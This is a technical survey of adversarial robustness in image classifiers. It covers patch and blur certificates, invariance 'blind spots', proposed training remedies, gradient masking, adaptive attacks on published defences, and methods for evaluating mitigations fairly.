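A patch attack can change a small area of an image in any way but cannot alter the rest. The L2 change can still be very large. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 2% of an ImageNet image, and changing the whole patch from black to white produces an L2 change of about 55.

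*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) adapts interval bounds to patch attacks. It lets each pixel inside the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and keeps the pixels outside at their known values. The attacker can choose where to put the patch, so the program has to repeat the calculation for every possible position. A 2 by 2 patch has 729 possible positions on an MNIST image. The table shows how the choice of positions during training affected a small convolutional network.

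| Positions used for each training image | Certified accuracy | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91.4% | about 100 |
| One at random | 82.6% | 1 |
| Ten at random | 87.3% | about 1.5 |
| Ten chosen by a guide | 88.5% | about 12 |

Larger images have many more positions, and interval bounds become loose in larger networks, so this approach does not extend easily to ImageNet. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal presented in 2022, works with any classifier. It covers parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one mask hides the patch wherever it is:

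1. Classify the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority, and add every other mask to it in turn.
3. If all the answers for such a mask stay the same when a second mask is added, return that answer. If this happens for none of them, return the majority answer from step 1.

The certificate requires the classifier to be right on the clean image under every pair of masks. If it is, the classifier also gives the right answer whenever a mask hides the patch, with or without a second mask. A wrong answer is possible only when the mask leaves some of the patch visible. Adding the mask that hides the patch corrects the answer, so the wrong one fails the check in step 3. The procedure therefore always returns the right class.

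On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had 83.9% accuracy on unaltered images and 62.1% certified accuracy against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The proof of robustness fails if a patch is too large for any of PatchCleanser's masks to cover completely. It also fails for faint changes to the whole image, which no mask can cover.

### Certificates for motion blur

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using a grid of weights called a kernel. Most combinations of weights do not look like blur, so a verifier that allows any kernel gives loose bounds. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, by Brückner and Lomuscio, instead uses known kernels for camera shake, box blur and sharpening, and makes their strength adjustable.

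A simple version blends the original image $x$ with a fully blurred copy $B(x)$:

$$x_z = x + z\,(B(x) - x), \qquad 0 \le z \le z_{\max}$$

A pixel with the value 0.9 and a blurred value of 0.5 becomes 0.9 − 0.4$z$. All the pixels depend on the same $z$, and the formula is linear, so it can serve as an extra first layer of the network. An existing verification program then only has to search over one number.

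Researchers have begun to account for blur in training as well as in verification. *Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (2026), Situational Intelligence's summary of a July 2026 paper, gives a shaking camera as the motivating case, since even slight blur might cause a critical system to fail.

Separate certificates for blur and pixel noise do not guarantee robustness to both together. Suppose the correct class leads by 1, and either change alone can reduce the lead by at most 0.6. Neither change alone can alter the prediction, but both together might reduce the lead to −0.2. Paper Notes' *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) describes VeriDou, a program that puts both changes into one extra layer so that a verifier can check them together.

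### Why each proof covers only a described family

All of these proofs have the same form. Someone writes down a function $T(x, a)$ that turns an image $x$ and some parameters $a$ into an altered image, and sets a range $A$ for the parameters. The program then proves that

$$f(T(x, a)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } a \in A$$

The statement covers only images that $T$ can produce. A proof for rotations does not extend to rotations in fog unless $T$ also includes fog, and a larger $T$ usually means looser bounds or a longer search. $T$ may also produce images whose true class has changed. For instance, a rotation range that includes half-turns would require a classifier to give 6 and 9 the same label.

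The function also has to match the physical world. In *veriFIRE* (2026), a study of an industrial wildfire detector, the sensor's manufacturer supplied an exact formula for its blur. The formula was too complicated for the verification program, so the researchers trained a small network to imitate it. The network takes four numbers (the target's two position coordinates, the spread of the blur and the intensity) and returns a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. Its errors on test data were below the sensor's noise level. Strictly, the proof applies only to the imitated blur, and the evidence that this matches the real sensor comes from measurement.

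Some changes have no convenient formula. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) covers an alternative in which a generative network learns $T$ from examples, such as photographs taken in different weather. A classifier can then train on the worst version of each image that the generator can produce, and a verification program can check the classifier over a range of the generator's settings. The proof still covers only changes the generator has learned to make, so it may not cover sleet if the generator's training images contained none.

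The table compares the defences. Except where it says "certified", the percentages are accuracy under particular attacks.

| Defence | Assumed change | Guarantee or measurement | Result outside the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity adversarial training | Up to 8/255 per value | About 49% on CIFAR-10 | About 5% when pixels move slightly |
| Training on three norms (Maini and colleagues) | L1, L2 and L-infinity changes within set limits | 47.0% on CIFAR-10 | No guarantee for changes of position or colour |
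| Training on shared changes (Xu and Singh) | The same change for every image | 35.62% certified | No guarantee for a change made for one image |
| Perceptual adversarial training | A limited LPIPS distance | Depends on the accuracy of LPIPS | About 28% under four attacks not used in training |
| Variation regularization | Features that vary little under known changes | A bound on the extra loss | Often better on new attacks, but the bound is unknown in advance |
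| DiffPure | Noise and denoising remove the attack | About 71% reported on CIFAR-10 | About 47% with better gradients |
| SmoothShift | An attack made without the defence in place | 69.8% on questions about photographs | Some improvement remains under adaptive attacks |
| TSS | Rotation by up to 30 degrees | 30.4% certified on ImageNet | No guarantee for larger angles |
| PatchCleanser | One square patch, 2% of the pixels | 62.1% certified on ImageNet | No guarantee for larger patches or changes to the whole image |
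| Blur verification (Brückner and Lomuscio) | Chosen kernels and strengths | Proof for each verified image | No guarantee for other kernels, or for blur with added noise |

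## Can blind spots be removed?

Standard robustness training does not make a classifier detect when an image's class has changed, so removing blind spots requires a different kind of training. Balasubramanian and colleagues expect this to be difficult because the high-confidence region around a photograph seems to extend towards images of every other class.

### The case that there are too many pairs

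Suppose the region for "goose" extended only towards pictures of terriers. A developer could then train the network on many varied pictures of geese and terriers, with an added contrastive objective that teaches it to give different outputs for the two. Balasubramanian and colleagues think this might work for a single pair of classes. But their searches succeeded for randomly chosen targets, so they argue that correcting pairs one by one would probably fail and might take too much computation.

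A rough estimate supports the concern about computation. Each extension leads to an individual image, so the searches would have to cover pairs of images rather than pairs of classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 999,000 ordered pairs, but a million training images form about a trillion. Level Set Traversal (LST) took about one second per search on one GPU, so searching every pair of images once at that speed would take more than 30,000 years.

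A developer could instead run one search per training image, with a random target. For a million images, this would take about 12 days on one GPU, compared with about five hours for the seven-step attacks that Mądry and colleagues used in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The developer would also have to repeat the searches during training, because the blind spots move as the network's parameters change. LST typically needs 200 to 400 steps, and after ten steps the picture still looks clearly different from the target.

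The number of steps a search needs depends partly on its settings. On the normally trained ResNet-50, 100 steps of 4% ended as close to the target on average as the usual 400 steps of 1%. The results of the shorter searches varied much more between images, so some of them probably ended far from their targets. Robust networks generally need more steps than normally trained ones.

Balasubramanian and colleagues hypothesize that blind spots are difficult to remove, but they did not train any network on LST images to test this.

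### Does each pair need its own correction?

A large number of pairs is an obstacle only if each one needs separate training. In ordinary classification training, the loss for a goose photograph compares the score for "goose" with the scores of all 999 other classes at once. Adversarial training doesn't go through every possible small change to an image, yet the resulting robustness partly carries over to new images.

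A network that reliably labels every image near a terrier photograph "terrier" has no blind spots of any other class there. Like a target-side certificate, this constraint rules them all out at once, and the number of such constraints grows with the number of images, not the number of pairs.

The LST measurements on adversarially trained networks suggest that one change to the training objective can affect many extensions at once. These networks were not trained on particular pairs of source and target images, but the searches ended further from randomly chosen targets than they did for normally trained networks. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the adversarially trained DeiT-S as much less under-sensitive by LPIPS distance, though the images the search produced for it still looked more like the target than the source.

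The searches may have ended further away simply because all networks had the same limit of 400 steps. A comparison with an unfinished search on the normal ResNet-50 makes this explanation less likely to be complete:

| Search | RMSE | L-infinity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ResNet-50, 200 steps | 0.052 | 0.133 | 0.064 |
| Adversarially trained DeiT-S, 400 steps | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.219 |

The search on the robust DeiT-S ended with an RMSE similar to that of an unobstructed search, but the remaining differences from the target were spread differently across the image. An unobstructed search fades the whole source image evenly, leaving only a faint version of it after 200 steps. On the robust DeiT-S, most of the image came close to the target, but a few pixel values hardly changed.

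The algorithm's settings help explain why. A value 0.82 away from its target would normally move about 0.008 toward it per step, and the confidence correction can push it back by at most 0.002. If the search ran for all 400 steps, the projection must have cancelled most of the movement at these values, which happens when the network's confidence is especially sensitive to them. The robust DeiT-S therefore probably resisted the removal of particular parts of the source image, but only a longer search could show whether that resistance lasts.

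The pair-counting argument is weaker than it first appears. However, current adversarial training does not solve the problem, because the robust ResNet-50 was also confident across more of the area between the source image and its blind spots.

### Moving class information into the scores

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues proposed a training loss to reduce under-sensitivity. They traced the problem to cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it.

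In one version of the shiftMNIST dataset, each training digit has an extra pixel near the left edge whose position gives away the class. With ten equally common digits, a label contains log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of information, and the pixel supplies all of it. A network can therefore reach a perfect training score without using the digit's shape, but a network that does this fails when the test images lack the pixel.

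Their remedy uses an invertible network, whose outputs together preserve everything in the image. For a digit with 784 pixels, ten outputs would be the class scores and the other 774 would have no effect on the prediction. A second classifier tries to predict the digit from these unused outputs, and the main network learns to prevent it from succeeding:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\phi} \; \big[-\log p_s(y) + \log p_n(y)\big]$$

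Here $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the parameters of the main network and the second classifier. The confidence in the correct label $y$ is $p_s(y)$ when calculated from the scores and $p_n(y)$ when calculated from the unused outputs. The last term is −0.01 if the second classifier is 99% confident in the correct digit, and −2.30 if it can only guess among ten digits. The main network can therefore lower its loss by removing information about the digit from the unused outputs. Since an invertible network cannot discard that information, it has to move the information into the scores.

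The full method adds a term that pushes the unused outputs toward a simple random distribution. Jacobsen and colleagues prove that the scores then keep all the information about the class when the test images change, if three conditions hold. The unused outputs must contain no information about the class after training, the change must not add any, and the scores and unused outputs must not reveal more about the class together than they do separately.

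After ordinary training, changing only the unused outputs could turn a digit into almost any other digit. With the new loss, the same procedure changed only the digit's style. The table gives error rates on shiftMNIST after the misleading clue was removed or, for background textures, assigned at random.

| Network and loss | Extra pixel | Background texture |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary loss | 73.80% | 87.83% |
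| Invertible network, ordinary loss | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The paper reports improvements of about 38 and 28 percentage points over a baseline ResNet. With the same invertible network, the new loss reduced the error by about 22 and 14 points. The network still misclassified more than a third of the digits in the easier test, so either training had not fully achieved what the theorem assumes, or the network had the right information in its scores but did not use it correctly.

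This second possibility also limits how much the loss could help against blind spots. A classifier's scores can differ enough to tell an image of a goose from one of a terrier, even when "goose" scores highest for both. Jacobsen and colleagues used ImageNet to demonstrate under-sensitivity, but they tested the remedy only on MNIST and shiftMNIST.

### Augmentation and generative classifiers

Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its training images, addresses misleading features more directly. A developer who knows that a feature should not affect the class can vary it at random in the copies, which makes it useless for prediction. In the artificial task that Tramèr and colleagues used to explain overly robust features, this would leave only the feature that defines the class, so the classifier could no longer reach high robust accuracy at an excessive radius by relying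 on the wrong feature.

In a test of data augmentation on MNIST, researchers rotated and shifted training digits slightly before adding adversarial changes. On digits whose class had changed, networks trained this way agreed with people more often than those trained without augmentation. Augmentation reduced the harm from training at too large a radius, but networks trained against large changes still agreed with people less often than an undefended network.

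The method also depends on knowing what to vary. Small rotations are an obvious choice for digits, but nobody has a complete list of the features a classifier should ignore when distinguishing a goose from a terrier.

A generative classifier takes a different approach. It learns what images of each class look like and chooses the class that best explains a new image. This might seem to prevent blind spots, because a model of geese should explain a picture of a terrier badly. ABS, a defence of this kind by Schott and others, did not have that advantage on MNIST. When Tramèr and colleagues tested it on digits that people had relabelled, it agreed with them less often than an undefended network:

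| Type of change | Undefended network | ABS |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 80% | 58% |
| L-infinity, up to 0.3 | 33% | 14% |
| L-infinity, up to 0.4 | 51% | 18% |

One possible reason is that generative models sometimes assign a high probability to images from outside the class they are meant to describe. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) cites earlier work that found this. The MNIST result concerns one generative design, so others might do better.

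### Training on images whose class has changed

The most direct remedy is to train the network on images that have changed class, using their new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They made 500 altered digits with the program by Tramèr and colleagues and had ten people label them. The most common answer became the training label.

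The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on 100 digits altered by PGD with a limit of 0.3 and on 100 digits that people altered by hand to change the class.

| Training | Unaltered digits | PGD attack | Changed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Adversarial | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Ordinary, then changed-class images | 95.0 | 0.0 | 77.9 |
| Adversarial, then changed-class images | 99.0 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
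| Adversarial and changed-class images together | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

Training on both kinds of image together worked better than training on one and then the other. Adversarial training had lowered accuracy on changed digits by 22 percentage points. The combined method recovered 13 of those points but lowered accuracy under the PGD attack by 10 points. No method did better on changed digits than ordinary training.

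Human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues used the program's labels instead, the ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%.

On a weighted average of the two kinds of robustness, the combined method came first when changed-class images made up between 43% and 90% of the attacks. With equal numbers of both, it led adversarial training by only 1.6 points (75.0% to 73.4%), which is too little to be meaningful with 100 test images of each kind. The combined method's results also fluctuated during training. At one point it reached 87% under the PGD attack and 76% on changed digits, but choosing the best point by its test results makes a method look better than it is.

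Rauter and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with more examples, other datasets and larger networks. Labelling might be easier for LST images from normally trained networks. These images look almost identical to their target photographs, so they could take the targets' labels. Training on them would then resemble ordinary adversarial training around those photographs, with changes somewhat larger than the usual limit. LST images from robust networks can contain visible traces of the source, so people would still have to check their labels.

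### Reducing excess margin

Another approach is to modify adversarial training. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training moves the decision boundary unnecessarily far from an image in some directions. Their method, Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT), reduces this excess by adding deliberately mislabelled examples. They report higher accuracy on unaltered images without a loss of robustness.

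Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, start from the same diagnosis and also aim to balance accuracy and robustness better. Neither paper presents its method as a remedy for blind spots, but a smaller margin could plausibly help, since the "goose" region would extend less far into the regions of neighbouring classes.

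Balasubramanian and colleagues included a HAT network trained on CIFAR-10 in their measurements, which provides a direct test on photographs. The natural comparison is TRADES, an older form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and for its altered version. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness*, HAT adds a term to the TRADES loss.

| Measure | TRADES | HAT |
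|---|---|---|
| RMSE from blind spot to target | 0.109 | 0.113 |
| LPIPS from blind spot to target | 0.074 | 0.079 |
| Mean confidence in source image | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| Mean confidence along straight lines | 0.878 | 0.862 |
| Mean confidence across triangles | 0.888 | 0.873 |

The differences are far smaller than the variation between images. HAT may improve accuracy near the training images, but it seems to leave the large high-confidence region almost unchanged. Other researchers trained the two networks and may have used different settings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra term.

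### A lower limit on sensitivity

In their 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues argue that researchers should control a classifier's invariance as well as its accuracy and sensitivity. One way to do this is to combine the Lipschitz limit with a lower one:

$$m\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|F(x)-F(x')\| \;\le\; L\,\|x-x'\|$$

If $m$ is above zero, two different images never have the same output. A residual block, which adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$, can guarantee this. If $g$ has a Lipschitz constant $c$ below 1, the correction can cancel at most a fraction $c$ of the difference between two inputs, so the block's limits are $m = 1-c$ and $L = 1+c$. But these limits loosen quickly with depth. With $c = 0.5$, ten blocks guarantee only that a difference is multiplied by a factor between 0.001 and 58.

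An artificial task in the same paper shows the kind of error that a lower limit could prevent. Each point has 500 coordinates and lies on one of two spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which one. It uses the point's distance from the centre, but leaves ten of the coordinates out of the calculation. It is almost perfect on ordinary test points, because ten coordinates contribute only about 2% of the squared distance. But an attacker can move a typical point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, a move of length about 0.7, and the classifier's output won't change.

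A lower limit on the whole network's sensitivity is not enough to remove blind spots in image classifiers. The invertible networks in the 2018 experiments never mapped two images to the same representation, yet Jacobsen and colleagues could produce very different ImageNet pictures with identical scores for all 1,000 classes. A useful lower limit would have to apply to the scores, and only for changes that alter the class, so setting one would require knowing which changes do.

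### Low confidence away from the data

A classifier could also become less confident whenever an image is unlike its training data. Hein and colleagues prove that ordinary ReLU networks do the opposite if their inputs are unbounded. Far enough out in almost any direction, the input stays within one linear piece of the network, so the scores change at constant rates:

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

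Here $\alpha$ is the factor by which the input grows, and $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants for class $k$. Suppose the scores of two classes grow at rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and their constant terms are equal. At $\alpha = 10$, the first class leads by 2 and has a confidence of 0.88. At $\alpha = 50$, it leads by 10 and has a confidence of 0.99995. Rescaling the scores afterwards does not prevent this rise in confidence, because the lead keeps growing.

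Pixel values have fixed limits, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues nevertheless designed a training method, ACET, to reduce high confidence in unfamiliar images. Half of each training batch is noise images, made from random values or the shuffled pixels of training images, with some blurring. ACET searches within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 from each noise image for the point where the network is most confident in any class, then trains the network to be less confident there.

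In networks trained on MNIST, photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ACET lowered confidence on noise and on images from unrelated datasets, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar. It also lowered confidence on some adversarial examples.

Bound propagation could turn this goal into a certificate. If $d_{jk}$ is a proven lower bound on $z_j - z_k$ throughout a ball around an image, the confidence in class $k$ cannot exceed

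$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{d_{jk}}}$$

For example, with ten classes and a bound of −0.5 for every rival, the confidence is at most 0.155 anywhere in the ball. As with other bound-propagation certificates, such a guarantee would be hard to obtain for large networks because their bounds are loose.

Training a network to give low confidence on noise does not remove a blind spot that looks like a terrier. That image closely resembles real photographs, so the network should confidently label it a terrier, and training on noise does little to produce that answer.

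Developers could also require the network to have low confidence on blends of two photographs, because the straight line from a goose to its blind spot passes through such blends. If this removed every high-confidence path from the goose to a picture of a terrier, the terrier picture would no longer meet the definition of a blind spot. But the network could still confidently label it "goose", which is the error that matters to users.

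## What evidence would show that a mitigation works beyond its tests?

Researchers have tested few remedies for blind spots but many defences against small changes to an image. Most of those defences turned out to be much weaker than their designers had reported, usually because the tests were weak. When an attack failed, the designers took this as a sign that the network was robust.

### Gradient masking

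Attacks such as PGD follow the gradient of the loss. A defence masks its gradients if they do not lead towards the adversarial examples that exist nearby. PGD then fails, but an attacker who searches another way can still succeed.

For example, suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change to a value usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But moving a value from 0.56 to 0.54 changes the rounded value from 0.6 to 0.5, so the defence makes this change five times larger while hiding the weakness from PGD.

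Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence's design can cause masking, and a way around each:

- Rounding and similar steps make gradients wrong or non-existent. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.
- Random changes to the image make gradients random too. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
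- Very long chains of calculation make gradients vanish or explode. The attacker describes the image with other variables, chosen so that the gradient does not have to pass through the chain.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. One of the six, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 against attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. The new attacks reduced this to 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. The encoding had made the network less robust, probably because the network was trained against an attack that the encoding weakened.

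The defence's original results already contained a warning. Images designed to fool a different network lowered its accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access to the defence left it at 80%. An attacker with more information should do at least as well. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of masking:

- An attack with one step works better than an attack with many.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
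- A larger limit does not make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit at all sometimes fails.

A defence can show none of these signs and still mask its gradients.

### Adaptive attacks on thirteen defences

Almost no designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether this was enough. They chose 13 defences published at three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They reported results for all the defences they had chosen, not just those that turned out to be easy to break.

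One of the 13 looked especially convincing. It combined a classifier with a detector for each class, and it rejected an image if the predicted class's detector gave it a low score. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier, then tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors. This wasted much of the permitted change to the image, because an attacker needs to fool only the predicted class's detector. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images, this attack reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

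Another defence's test appeared to contain a programming error. Its version of PGD used the raw gradient instead of just its sign, so the steps were extremely small whenever the classifier was confident. At one limit, this attack succeeded on 8.5% of images, while the same program with a different loss succeeded on more than 32%.

All the techniques needed to defeat the 13 defences already existed, but no single attack would have defeated them all. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combinations of weak defences were not much harder to defeat than the individual defences.

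### A defence from 2024

"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a classifier that takes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and makes predictions from several layers of the network. CrossMax then rescales the layers' scores and takes the third-highest score for each class, so that no single layer can decide the result. The paper reported accuracy under attack at 8/255 of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100.

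When an attack on the defended network started from a blank image and raised the score for "cat", the image developed features of a cat. Adversarially trained networks behave the same way, so this result suggested that the gradients were useful and that the network relied on features people recognise.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its public code and attacked it with increasingly well-adapted versions of PGD. The table gives the remaining accuracy in per cent. From the third row on, each attack adds to the one before.

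| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Designed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The evaluation used only 100 test images per dataset, but a drop of 50 percentage points is far too large to be a sampling error. The gradients had looked meaningful to people, so gradients that look meaningful are weak evidence of robustness.

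Testing the original attack would have revealed the problem. In this test, the evaluator replaces the network's last layer with one that guarantees every image has an adversarial example nearby, so a good attack should succeed every time. The defence's original attack succeeded in only 60% of trials.

The first version of the re-evaluation was wrong too. It ran several attacks in a row and measured each one's change from the previous attack's output instead of the original image, so the total change could be ten times the limit. Fort found the error, and Zhang and colleagues corrected it. They now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program, so that anyone can measure the changes and confirm the defence's answers without trusting the attack program.

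### What AutoAttack standardised

Before AutoAttack, designers of defences usually chose the attack settings for their own tests, and poor settings could make a defence look strong. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to remove this choice. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes its four parts: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes and use different losses, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), many defences that had seemed reliable did significantly worse under such stricter tests.

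AutoAttack's fixed settings make results comparable between defences, but they also prevent it from adapting to a new one. Even ordinary PGD with many steps worked better than AutoAttack against the 2024 defence. AutoAttack results, like other measures of robust accuracy, don't show whether a network has blind spots.

Robustness remains difficult to evaluate. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still lists masked gradients, poor attack settings and too narrow a range of attacks as the common mistakes. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, found no single evaluation procedure that works across ordinary networks, randomised networks, models that combine images and text, and AI agents.

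The same mistake appears in privacy research. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a network's training images. Researchers had tested these defences with fixed attacks, and simple adaptations of the attacks recovered substantially more information.

### From a claim to a fair test

A team should state its claim before testing. Athalye and colleagues give the example of 90% accuracy against L-infinity changes of up to 0.031 by an attacker with full access to the model. A claim about blind spots would also have to specify the source and target images, the confidence the path must keep, and how close to the target the search must come. Without a claim stated in advance, a team could try many measures and report the one that improved. If a useless remedy has a 5% chance of appearing to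 work on each of ten independent measures, it has about a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one.

People who did not design the remedy should then attack it with full knowledge of how it works. This catches claims of robustness that are based on an attack having failed, as with the defences above. If the designers change the remedy in response, the attackers need to adapt their attack again. The test should not limit the attackers' computing time, because a network is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

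The results should also count an image as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose one attack fools a network on half of the images and another fools it on the other half. Reporting either attack alone gives an accuracy of 50%, although an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image.

Another group should choose new kinds of image changes to test the network on after it is final. Developers can tune their networks to any public benchmark of unforeseen attacks, and changes chosen later can reveal this tuning, provided that the designers do not use the results to improve the mitigation and then report the same test again.

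Testing a mitigation on several architectures and datasets can show whether a result depends on one network. For example, adversarial training raised triangle confidence in ResNet-50 but not in DeiT-S. The networks should also be unrelated. In their study of controversial images, Reznik and colleagues had to exclude seven of the 24 highest-ranked candidates because they were related to other networks.

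### Tests that require the answer to change

None of these precautions would expose a classifier that resists attacks by ignoring the image. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) shows why for vision-language models that read charts. A common test redraws a chart in a different style and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. A model that always adds 5 to the true value passes this test.

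Their alternative is to change the chart's data, so that the right answer must change by a known amount. Let $a$ be the right answer, $e(a)$ the model's answer and $\varphi(a)$ the right answer after the edit. The edit fails to reveal an error whenever

$$e(\varphi(a)) = \varphi(e(a))$$

Changing only the style doesn't change the right answer, so $\varphi(a) = a$. If the model's error doesn't depend on style, the two sides are always equal, and no number of style changes can reveal the error. The table shows an example where the true value is 20 and the model always adds 5.

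| Edit | Expected from the first answer of 25 | Model's new answer | Error revealed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New style | 25 | 25 | No |
| Every value raised by 10 | 35 | 35 | No |
| Every value doubled | 50 | 45 | Yes |

If a model doubled every value it read, raising the values by a fixed amount would reveal the error, but doubling them would not. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that the two edits together reveal every error that consists of multiplying by a constant, adding a constant, or both.

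They then tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 900 questions about charts. In 97 cases the answer was wrong but hardly changed with the chart's style. Editing the data flagged 53.6% of these errors and 14% of the correct answers. The style test flagged none of the errors, because they had selected errors that it misses. They had predicted which edits would work, including some failures. For instance, swapping two labels flagged only 2 of the 31 errors on which they tried it.

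That prediction held better for some models than for others, which is another reason to test several networks. The same swap caught 52.5% of such errors on InternVL2-8B.

No formula gives the right label for an edited photograph, but the argument still applies. Robust accuracy tests only changes that should preserve the label, so it cannot reveal a classifier that ignores real changes of class. *Relational Response Fields* (2026) contains a related proof that, for language models, consistency checks alone cannot distinguish a correct set of answers from some incorrect ones.

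### Scoring both failures

A two-sided test uses images whose label people keep and images whose label people change. For each altered image $x'$, the classifier is right only if $f(x') = \mathcal{O}(x')$, where $\mathcal{O}$ is again the judgement of human viewers. The test gives two scores:

- The keep score is the share of correct answers on images that people still place in the original class.
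- The change score is the share of correct answers on images that people now place in a different class.

A classifier that always answers "goose" has a keep score of 100% on altered geese and a change score of 0%. The change score must require the correct new label, not just a different one. Khanbayov and Kurban show that a model which consistently confuses two labels passes a test that swaps them. Similarly, a classifier that calls every goose a terrier and every terrier a goose would change its answer when the image changes from one to the other, but both answers would be wrong.

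A report should give both scores, because their average can hide a failure. In the MNIST experiment by Rauter and colleagues, combining adversarial training with changed-class images barely improved the average but raised the lower of the two scores from 58% to 71%. The lower score matters more to a user who cannot predict which kind of change an attacker will choose.

Overall accuracy can also hide changes that offset each other. When Wani and colleagues shifted images sideways, a vision-language model got 694 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, but it also corrected 618 earlier mistakes, so its number of correct answers fell by only 76.

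People must provide the labels, but this need not cost much. Reznik and colleagues paid 64 participants $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, about $256 in total. Choosing among many classes would take longer than choosing between two. Images on which people disagree should not count towards either score, but a report should include the number of such images.

### Comparing blind spots fairly

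When measuring blind spots, researchers should continue each search until it reaches a set distance from its target, because triangle confidence depends on how early the search stops. They should also report how often searches fail to reach that distance. These precautions would reveal whether a mitigation only slows a search that is limited to 400 steps.

Researchers must also adapt the search to the new training. Level Set Traversal (LST) was designed for networks that had never trained against it, so a remedy might make LST fail at its usual settings without removing the blind spots. If the remedy lowers confidence on blends of two photographs, researchers should look for a curved path around the blends, much as Vrabel and colleagues found detours around barriers. They could also start with a targeted attack on the terrier photograph and look for a path from the result back to the goose.

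### An imagined remedy

Suppose a team announces a training method that removes blind spots from a ResNet-50. The team tests it on 300 random pairs of photographs, each with a source and a target. The attacker succeeds by finding an image within an RMSE of 0.05 of the target that the network still confidently assigns to the source's class, and that a high-confidence path connects to the source. The first test adds random noise to the target and checks whether the network confidently assigns the result to the source's class. The second runs LST for the usual 400 steps. The attacker never succeeds in either test.

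The first result gives a bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The team can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such random trials would fail. If it had used only 60 source photographs with five targets each, the trials might not have been independent. In the worst case, where all five trials for a source always had the same outcome, the bound would rise to about 4.9%.

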